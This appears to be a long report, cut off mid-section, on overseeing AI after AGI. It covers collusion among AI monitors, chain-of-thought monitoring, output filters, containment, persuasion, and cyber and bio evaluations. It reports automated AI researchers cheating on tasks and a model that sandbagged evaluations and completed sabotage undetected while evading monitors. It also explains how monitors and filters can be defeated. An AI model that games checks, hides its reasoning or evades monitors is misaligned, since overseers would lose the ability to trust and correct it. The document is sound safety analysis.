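Suppose a plot can succeed only if ten monitors all keep quiet, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them reports it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, if they decide independently, but 80% if they are copies that all decide alike. Similar monitors are therefore more likely to all stay silent about a plot they have noticed, as well as to all make the same mistakes.

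Yudkowsky replied that if twenty AIs are much smarter than people and would all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think that people can prevent it. Each AI could predict how the others would behave and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same. He accepted that people might keep weaker AIs from cooperating but asked, as he had in 2021, how weaker AIs could stop stronger ones. He also objected that an AI that polices others has to think constantly about minds and deception. He would rather build one that thinks only about engineering, and sound an alarm if it starts to think about minds at all.

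Drexler answered that he needs only one arrangement in which collusion fails, whereas his opponents, who dismiss the whole approach, must show that collusion succeeds in every arrangement. That would take something like a theorem, and nobody has produced one. He replied to the question about stronger AIs that people could use weaker ones to design and test defences. The defenders would move first and could gather far more material resources, so the plans of later AIs might have limited effect.

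Another participant worried about copies of the same AI, which have little reason to betray one another. Drexler would treat any number of copies as a single source of information. He would also keep them from sharing a clock, and rerun them from saved states in different situations to see whether their answers change.

The dispute is easier to follow with a few symbols. Let B be what an AI would gain from a successful plot, s the chance that it succeeds, and R what the AI would gain by reporting it. An AI that cares only about its own gain joins the plot if

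sB > R.

Drexler's conditions lower s, the chance that a plot among AIs succeeds. Yudkowsky thinks that capable AIs could push s close to one. For a misaligned AI, B, the benefit of a successful plot, might be control of the future, which few rewards can match. But if Barak is right that AIs with different tasks will have no shared goal, B is close to zero, so they would have almost nothing to gain by plotting.

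Drexler's logic is stronger, since a plot can be possible without being inevitable. But his design suits AIs that answer separate questions and then forget them. AI police would work for years, remember suspects, exchange information and watch how other AIs respond, so several of their traits fall in the left-hand column. A government could keep some of his safeguards, such as using AIs from different makers and limiting how they communicate, but it would lose others by giving the AI police what they need to do their job.

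### Borrowing from the rules against cartels

Idowu and colleagues look for further safeguards in the rules that stop companies from fixing prices. Governments punish cartels, reward members who confess, audit records, design markets where such agreements are hard to keep, and separate inspectors from those they inspect.

Rewarding confession has worked well with companies. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. An AI equivalent would give the best reward to the first agent to report a plot, so each would have reason to fear that another would report first. In the symbols above, this raises R and lowers s.

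Experiments offer some support for such rules, but only in simulated markets, and none of the programs tested was trying to take over. Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Chica and colleagues found that a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average nearly eliminated this collusion. Keppo and colleagues found less collusion among language models when there were more of them and they used different algorithms, as Drexler would expect.

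The analogy also fails in other ways. A company cannot easily shed its criminal record, but a developer can slightly alter a punished AI and release it as a new one. Agents might file false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. When two AIs act alike, an inspector may be unable to tell whether they have an agreement or only the same training. The rules can also conflict, since agents that cannot communicate freely may be unable to report a plot.

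### AIs that correct other AIs

The best recent evidence for AI policing comes from using AIs to improve other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten faults in small models, including deception, power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies spent up to 48 hours inventing and testing training methods and sharing the results. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the copies had never seen.

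For seven of the faults, 28 experienced human researchers also proposed methods, and the best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. The conditions favoured the AIs, because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In another trial, a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which scores 158. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. So a slightly weaker AI can help to correct a stronger one. But the two models were only two points apart, the same gap as between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, and the supervisor could measure every fault it was trying to fix. Chen and colleagues warn that their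 results may not carry over to work that is hard to check, or to faults that nobody has a test for yet.

The automated researchers also needed policing. An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the researchers resubmitted the same model to try for a lucky score. In others, they copied the format of a test or disguised a banned plan so the reviewer wouldn't recognize it. None of these attempts became a reported result.

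The 2.4% is a minimum because it leaves out whatever the monitor missed. Opus 4.8 also did the final review of suspected cheating by copies of itself, so any blind spot they shared would not have shown up in the figures. Chen and colleagues add that the AI researchers were not trying very hard to avoid detection. Some wrote in their reasoning, which the monitor could read, that they planned to mislead the reviewer.

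### Reading an AI's reasoning

Many current models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it may catch bad intentions before the model acts on them. This also partly makes up for the monitor being less capable than the model, since it can recognise a plan it could not have thought of. OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper that called this kind of oversight valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

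In March 2026 the method still looked fairly robust. OpenAI tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks that asked them to control their written reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. Bishop (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* that the models failed badly. Models that fail at this probably cannot keep a plot out of their reasoning either.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being noticed, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, so the risk may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

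OpenAI also considers Astra the better-behaved model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the warnings depend partly on what a model writes in its reasoning, some of this drop may reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

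The decline may continue for commercial reasons. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a design called a looped Transformer, which can process text several times before writing the next word. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra than about competitors who might take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

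Monitors can still watch what a model does, such as the files it opens and the messages it sends, but they have to infer its purpose from those actions, and an AI can spread a plan over many steps that each look harmless. A single generation of models weakened a safeguard that had looked sound in the spring, and a world five years into AGI would have gone through many generations.

### Who checks the monitors

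If people cannot check the AIs directly, they may not be able to check the monitors either. A second layer of monitors would have the same problem. Having the monitors watch one another would expose a single disloyal monitor, but not a flaw or an aim that most of them shared.

People can test a monitor without understanding how it works, by planting dangerous actions and counting how many it catches. To be 95% confident that its miss rate is below m, they need about 3/m tests in a row without a miss, which is about 300 tests for a miss rate of 1% and 24,000 for the 0.0125% expected from three independent monitors. The result holds only if the monitor cannot distinguish tests from real cases, and only for the kinds of danger that people thought to plant.

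The whole check also has to be repeated whenever better AIs require better monitors. The usual plan is for each generation of trusted AIs to vet the next. If a single failed handover means permanent loss of control, as Engels and colleagues suppose, the risk builds up with each handover. If each handover has a 5% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control after five years is about 60% with a new generation every six months and 77% with a new generation every year. Slower replacement means fewer handovers, but it also leaves the old monitors in service for longer while the AIs they watch become more capable.

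## Screening what AIs say and send

An AI in a data centre can do little to the outside world until something leaves the computer, such as an answer, a program, a design, a payment or an order for parts. Screening means checking these outputs before they reach the receiver and stopping the dangerous ones. People can check outputs even if they cannot read the AI's aims and do not fully trust the AIs that watch it.

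### Four kinds of traffic

| Traffic | What a screener would look for | Who could check it | What a miss could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to AI | Requests for help with an attack, and text that hijacks an AI agent | The company that runs the AI | An attacker gains an expert assistant |
| AI to people | Manipulation, false claims, dangerous instructions | The same company, or an AI that works for the reader | A bad decision, which people can often reverse |
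| AI to AI | Plots, stolen code, instructions to misbehave | The operator of the network the AIs use | A failure that spreads faster than people can react |
| AI to the physical world | Dangerous designs, orders for materials, commands to machines | The laboratory, factory, bank or supplier that receives the order | Deaths or damage that nobody can undo |

Failing to catch a dangerous AI output does the most harm when the output reaches the physical world, but screening is also easiest there. Orders are much rarer than messages, and a firm can usually wait a day before filling one, as laboratories that screen DNA orders do. People's requests to AIs are harder to screen, because no company sees what they type into an open-weight model on their own computers.

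### The sealed computer

The strictest screen lets almost nothing out, and computer scientists studied it long before anyone was close to AGI. In 1973 Butler Lampson asked how someone could run a borrowed program on private data without letting the program pass the data on, which he called the confinement problem. Blocking the program's messages is not enough, because it can also leak data through side effects. For example, it can vary how heavily it uses the disk, and another program on the same machine can read the resulting slowdowns as a code. Even the bill for the program's services can carry information.

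In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a similar arrangement for AGI, an "oracle" that affects the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an AI free to act, but would still be dangerous. It could manipulate the people who read its answers, and it would be acting through them if they built what it described.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy, 2016) covers the period before an AGI is released. Developers have to test an AGI to find out whether it is safe, but the test itself may be dangerous because the AGI might tamper with it, copy itself to the internet or persuade staff to do something reckless. Babcock and his colleagues looked for a container that would hold an AGI whose abilities and motives were still unknown.

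A sealed computer suits testing better than daily use. An AGI that runs an office has to send emails and make payments, and each of these is a possible way out of containment. Five years into AGI, most copies would do this kind of work, so a screener would have to judge what they send instead of blocking it all.

### What mathematics rules out

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021) that no screener can judge perfectly. They prove that no checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people.

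1. Take any program T that cannot itself affect the outside world. It may finish, or it may run for ever.
2. Write a new program that runs T and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether T finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer that question correctly for every T. The checker therefore cannot exist.

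The proof is sound, but it applies only to a checker that must judge every possible program correctly. A screener that blocks every program it cannot clear will stop some harmless ones, but it can avoid passing a harmful one.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) reply similarly that although nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is safe, engineers can build an unlimited number of provably safe AIs from parts and operations already proved safe. They could also attach a "judge", a program that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless standard answer. This works for any AI that is certain to finish computing. The guarantee can fail for an agent, which acts, looks at the result and acts again, because this loop may never end. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent to stop after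 a fixed number of steps.

Alfonseca and colleagues had considered and rejected restricted programs. They wrote that formal checking works for tasks like train scheduling, but that people want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, which requires it to take in the state of the world. Their objection is about usefulness, and it leaves open how much useful work a restricted AI could do.

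Writing the judge is the harder problem, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. Even when every possible case could in theory be checked in advance, there are far too many to check in practice. At eight bits per character, a 100-character message can take 2⁸⁰⁰ forms, more than 10²⁴⁰. People must therefore give the judge a rule for telling dangerous outputs from safe ones.

### Designs that nobody can check by eye

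Suppose an AI designs a protein, and a laboratory has to decide whether to make it. In a 2021 chat, Yudkowsky argued that people cannot work out from a DNA sequence what the protein will do in the world, so their approval means little. Another participant suggested checking the AI's reasoning, since following an argument is easier than inventing one. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could make a false argument convincing, and might manipulate readers in ways they would not understand even after someone explained the trick. People would therefore need good reason to trust the AI before reading the explanation that was supposed to give them that reason.

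His reply is strong against explanations in ordinary language. A mathematical proof in a formal language is safer, because eloquence has no effect on the program that checks it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building AI safety on such proofs. An AI would attach to each program it wrote a proof that the program met requirements set by people. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would not act on anything without a valid proof. The AI that wrote the proof would not need to be trustworthy, since even a superintelligence cannot prove something false.

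Proofs are easy to check, and one program that does so for a widely used formal system is only 300 lines long. Finding proofs was still difficult in 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AIs would soon become good at it. They had some reason to hope, because an OpenAI program had proved 56.5% of the theorems in the formal system's library in 2020, and one from Meta had proved 82.6% in 2022.

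People would still have to write the requirements, with help from AIs. Omohundro had put the idea to Yudkowsky in the 2021 chat, and Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would prove. A neural network is a huge collection of numbers, and proving how accurately a computer multiplies them doesn't show whether the AI will kill anyone. Omohundro answered that people should constrain what the AI does, for instance by proving that a robot butler cannot leave the house. In their paper, he and Tegmark go further and expect that the AIs people finally use won't be neural networks. Other AIs would extract what the networks had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that people can verify. Such systems would be very different from those now closest to AGI.

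In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that a proof covers symbols, not the world they describe. Engineers formally checked the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that bugs would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure to software.

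Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the demand for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

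A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that supporters of formal proof had also proposed much narrower checks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine seems feasible because it only has to compare sequences with a list. The table sorts some dangers by how much of each a proof could cover.

| Danger | Can people state it formally? | What the proof would leave out |
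|---|---|---|
| Someone enters a computer without a valid password or key | Yes | Stolen passwords, bribed staff, faulty hardware |
| A drone leaves its permitted area | Yes, if its sensors work | False location signals |
| A DNA synthesiser makes a pathogen on a list | Yes | Pathogens that are not on the list |
| A new protein harms people | No, because nobody has an accurate enough model of the body | Nearly everything that matters |
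| A message misleads its reader | No, because even true statements can mislead | Nearly everything that matters |

Proofs are most useful in computer security, because code and data are made of symbols. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable AI may find. That follows within a precise mathematical model, but a real laboratory can also fail in ways the model leaves out. Screeners will have to rely on fallible judgement for new biological designs and ordinary conversation.

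### When the reader is the weak point

Conversation also exposes the screeners to persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first version June 2026) compares how well current AIs and skilled humans persuade people, using four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid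 research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost. No human in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AIs' average.

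In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for the charity for years raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AIs seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing false claims, since the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had lied.

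When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned the participants again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months after the first.

These results partly support Yudkowsky's fear. They show no sign of a trick that takes over the reader's mind, and moving a stranger's opinion of a policy by 13 points is much easier than persuading a trained supervisor to break a rule. But the AIs in the study were far short of superintelligence. And although the effect fades within a year, that offers little protection, because a supervisor needs to break the rule only once.

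The experiment also suggests limiting how much and how fast an AI can write to its supervisors, a safeguard that does not depend on judging content. On this evidence, the limits would make the AI about as persuasive as an expert human persuader. Supervisors would lose some useful information and could still be persuaded, but they would have more time to check each claim.

### The arithmetic of filters

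Most screening will have to be automatic, and even a very accurate filter performs badly when dangerous messages are rare. Suppose AIs send 10 billion messages a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. If N is the number of messages, d the number of dangerous ones, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless ones that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is

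cd / (cd + f(N − d)).

The filter raises about 10 million alarms a day, and only about one in a million is real. At one minute per alarm, checking them all would take more than 20,000 full-time staff. The filter also misses one dangerous message every ten days, or about 180 in five years.

A second filter can reduce either the false alarms or the misses, but not both. The table's figures are for a second filter that is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, so they are optimistic for filters that miss the same things.

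| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Staff needed | Dangerous messages missed in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10 million | 20,800 | About 180 |
| Two filters, alarm only if both flag the message | 10,000 | 21 | About 360 |
| Two filters, alarm if either flags it | 20 million | 41,600 | About 2 |

The risk from missed messages depends on how many of them later defences stop. If one missed message in 1,000 led to a catastrophe, 180 misses would carry a risk of about 16%. If later defences stopped all but one in 10,000, the risk would be about 2%.

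These figures also assume that attackers do not adapt. If each rewording of a dangerous message has its own 1% chance of getting through, someone who keeps trying has a better than even chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. The operator therefore has to cut senders off after a few alarms. But a user who sends 100 harmless messages a day will trigger a false alarm about every ten days, so the operator needs some other way to tell ordinary users from attackers.

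The same filter works much better on orders and designs. Suppose AIs send 100,000 orders a day to laboratories and factories, and again 10 are dangerous. The filter would raise about 110 alarms a day, and about one in eleven would be real. A small staff could investigate them all, although the filter would still miss about 180 dangerous orders over five years. This is a good reason to focus most human effort on the point where AI output becomes something physical.

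### Controlled markets for AI agents

A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a danger that arises from many individually harmless messages. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case called "patchwork AGI", in which many agents, none of them an AGI, divide up work according to their skills and tools until together they can do nearly everything a person can. This could happen without anyone noticing, because no single system has changed.

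The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, propose to confine agents to a controlled market, separate from the open internet, the financial system and vital infrastructure. It would have several safeguards:

- Agents get outside data only through approved connections, and a person confirms any output with serious consequences.
- Every agent has an identity that nobody can forge, tied to a legal owner. An agent that creates another agent passes this link on.
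- Before it takes on a risky task, an agent pays a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
- Firewalls divide the market into parts. An agent that runs code cannot directly call one that handles sensitive data, and has to go through a slow, monitored gateway.
- Circuit breakers slow or halt activity if transactions suddenly surge or one group of agents takes over too much computing power.

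Most of these safeguards work without anyone understanding what the agents say. A firewall or a limit on transactions, for example, slows a plot even if nobody has decoded it. This helps because, even inside such a market, content checks can miss hidden signals that only the receiving AI can read. Identities also help against an attacker who keeps rewording a message, since he cannot easily return under a new name.

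Tomašev and colleagues point out several weaknesses. One, which they call the leakage problem, is that the market is valuable only if its agents can affect the world, but every channel that lets them do so is a possible way out. Agents could also overwhelm or manipulate the people who confirm their outputs. They may learn what trips the circuit breakers and stay just below that level, so operators would have to keep the triggers secret and change them. Agents can collude without exchanging messages, as pricing programs do. Safety checks take time and money, so careless agents may undercut careful ones unless customers pay extra for certified safety. Finally, whoever controls the identity register and can halt the market has a lot of power, whether that is a group of people or the agents themselves.

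The proposal would be easiest to carry out before agents are widespread. After five years of AGI, agents would already be working on the open internet, and many owners would not want to move them into the market. Governments could require banks and cloud companies to deal only with registered agents, which would make it difficult for unregistered agents to operate outside the market. This would not affect agents whose owners had their own computers and needed little from anyone else. Many of the measures are also still only ideas.

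### Privacy and encryption

Screening on this scale would mean reading a lot of private correspondence. In the example with one filter, staff would open 10 million harmless messages a day, or about 18 billion over five years, which is more than two for every person alive. Many messages between AIs would also be private, because agents that book doctors' appointments and manage bank accounts write about their owners' affairs.

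Keeping records raises the same difficulty. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts held in Valencia in March 2026. Investigators need logs of what an agent did and for whom to find out why it did harm, but such logs can become a form of surveillance. A medical AI that could make a fatal mistake needs an audit trail, which may contain intimate details about patients. Others with access to the trail may use it for purposes unrelated to safety. Jenkins and colleagues suggest storing records in layers, showing each investigator only what they are entitled to see, and deleting routine data sooner than evidence. They add that engineering cannot settle how much privacy to give up for accountability.

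End-to-end encryption makes screening even harder because only the sender's and receiver's devices can read a message, so a filter between them can't check its contents. A government could forbid such encryption, but everyone's messages would then be open to any AI that broke into the network. Tegmark and Omohundro include encrypted communication among the things people should secure against AI. Alternatively, the filter could run on the sender's device before the message is encrypted. This would catch careless senders, but the most dangerous ones would remove the filter or use a device without one.

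Cryptography may offer a partial solution. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest combining such proofs with verified software to guarantee exactly what information a system reveals and when. In principle, a sender could prove that an encrypted message had passed an agreed filter without showing the message to anyone, and the network could block messages without a proof. But the proof would show only that the filter had approved the message, and the filter would still make the same mistakes. It would reject 10 million harmless messages a day, and their senders would have to let somebody read them or not send them.

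## Does defence keep up with attack?

Filters and monitors will miss some attacks, so the outcome depends heavily on what those attacks can do. The **offence-defence balance** describes whether attack or defence is cheaper and easier with a given technology. It varies considerably between threats.

### Why the balance differs by threat

Part of the difference is how many points a defender has to guard. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a hole that an attacker can use. The attacker needs only one hole, and the chance that there are none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) blame this "many-to-one" problem for the frequent success of attackers in the past. But when an attack has many steps that all have to work, the defender has the numerical advantage,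 because stopping any one step is enough.

The speed of repair matters too. A software company can send the same fix to a million computers in a day, but someone has to manufacture and inject every dose of a vaccine. Who gets a new tool first also matters, as Buterin argued about AIs that find bugs.

| Threat | What defenders have to guard | How a repair spreads | Who has the advantage today, according to otto.barten and Martin |
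|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | Every person | Dose by dose, building by building | Strongly the attacker |
| Hacking | Every program and device | By download, once someone has written the fix | Moderately the attacker |
| Mass persuasion | Every reader | Slowly, through better habits and advice | Unclear, perhaps the attacker |
| Physical attack | Power stations, data centres, cities | By construction | Depends on the context |

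The verdicts in the last column are judgements that otto.barten and Martin call speculative, and AI helped them write the text. Their argument about how the threats combine is more useful. They argue that the whole defence fails if attackers can win in just one area and winning there is enough to take over, which they call the "single domain theorem".

For example, suppose defenders stop 99% of attacks on computers, 99% of attempts at mass persuasion and 70% of engineered pandemics. An attacker who chose among the three at random would fail 89% of the time. One who chose a pandemic would succeed 30% of the time, even if defenders stopped 99.9% of the other two kinds of attack. The theorem is true almost by definition. The remaining dispute is whether success in any single area is enough.

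### Defenders who have to obey the law

A defensive AI that does what its owners want must obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does, whereas a rogue AI can copy itself onto hacked servers and hire helpers with stolen money. otto.barten and Martin consider what powers a defensive AI would have in different institutions. A private security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but do little outside them. A police AI could act only after someone had broken a law, and only on its own territory, so it could not stop an AI that gained power by lawful persuasion or worked from abroad. An army's or secret service's AI could act more widely, but it would risk starting a war. The owner of a dangerous AI might also refuse to let anyone switch it off, because he thinks it harmless or wants it to take over.

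Governments could give defensive AIs more freedom, but those AIs would then be more dangerous to citizens. The law also helps defenders in some ways. They can openly raise money, hire staff and ask the authorities for help, while a rogue AI has to hide. They can also get a court order to cut off a data centre's power. Having to obey the law therefore hurts defenders most when an attack is over before anyone can get permission to respond, or when the best response needs the consent of millions. For example, a vaccine that spreads from person to person might spread faster than an engineered disease, but otto.barten and Martin are unsure whether it would be legal or the public would accept it.

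### Measuring attacks on computers

The best measurements concern hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, called The Last Ones. The AI starts with access to one part and has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, the first version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the results for May.

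| Model | Reported | Complete takeovers | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | not given |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the 32-step attack.

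Small improvements in the reliability of each step compound over a long attack. If each of 32 steps has the same chance p of success, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³². Raising p from about 96.3% to about 98.4% therefore doubles the attack's chance of success from 30% to 60%.

The same arithmetic works for defenders. If they had a 5% chance of detecting and stopping the intruder at each step, its 60% chance of success would fall to about 12%. AISI's simulation had no defenders and did not penalise the AI for setting off alarms, so the results show what these models can do to a small, poorly protected network, not a well-guarded one. But an attacker can try again, and according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of this size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Success would therefore be cheap even at 12% per attempt, unless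 failed attempts put the defenders on guard.

AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks an AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

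If an eight-month doubling time lasted five years, 16 minutes would become about 48 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would become about 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. AISI does not predict that either trend will last. It has only six tasks that take eight hours or more. It also limits how much text the models may process, because without the limit they succeed too often to measure.

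### Finding holes and closing them

The same skill lets defenders find holes before attackers do. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not release the model to everyone, but gave it to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, in an effort called Project Glasswing. Within about a month, these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions earlier.

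Anthropic also searched for security flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free for anyone to use and often maintained by volunteers. Repairs to these projects have gone badly. The table combines Anthropic's figures, the May count that Openwall (2026) quotes from Anthropic's public dashboard, and the analysis in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

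| Flaws in open-source software | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Passed on to the maintainers | 1,596 | about 5,100 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 217 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed fell from about 6% to 4%. In May Anthropic explained that most maintainers had only just received the reports, that some fix flaws without announcing it, and that many were overloaded. Some had asked it to slow down. After seven months, the newness of the reports explains less of the low rate. Unannounced fixes may explain some of it, because the security company VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice as many as Anthropic lists as fixed. But VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes since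 September.

Some of the findings are not real flaws. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, checked 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Experts had confirmed about 90% of an earlier sample, but Anthropic has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to receive them. Outsiders cannot easily judge the rest, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

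Companies repair their own code much faster. Business customers used a publicly available Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The delay therefore comes less from the AI than from the people who must check each report and write the fix. Anthropic can find a flaw in someone else's program but has no right to fix it, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it that day.

A fix also protects nobody until users install it. Verizon found that in 2025 the more than 13,000 organisations it studied fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. The year before, the figure was 38%. CyberScoop reports that the median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. These data end in October 2025, as CPO Magazine points out, so the new models did not cause the decline, but they have probably added to the work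 since. Microsoft's July 2026 update covered 622 flaws, three times the previous record, set a month earlier.

Attackers are also getting faster. Among the flaws they were known to use in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. A 43-day repair is still fast enough for the median flaw. But VulnCheck found that attackers had used 23% of the flaws on or before the day of publication, and installing fixes faster doesn't prevent those attacks.

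So far, AI has not caused a wave of break-ins through newly found flaws. The Decoder reports that attackers had used 14 (1.3%) of the published flaws that AI had found, about the same rate as for flaws in general. VulnCheck's researcher concluded that the best models were, for now, more likely to help defenders. But the count leaves out any flaw that an attacker has found with AI and kept secret. It also covers only half a year, which is too short to judge much about the fifth year of AGI.

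### Biology

In biology, the most careful evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human help on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

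Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

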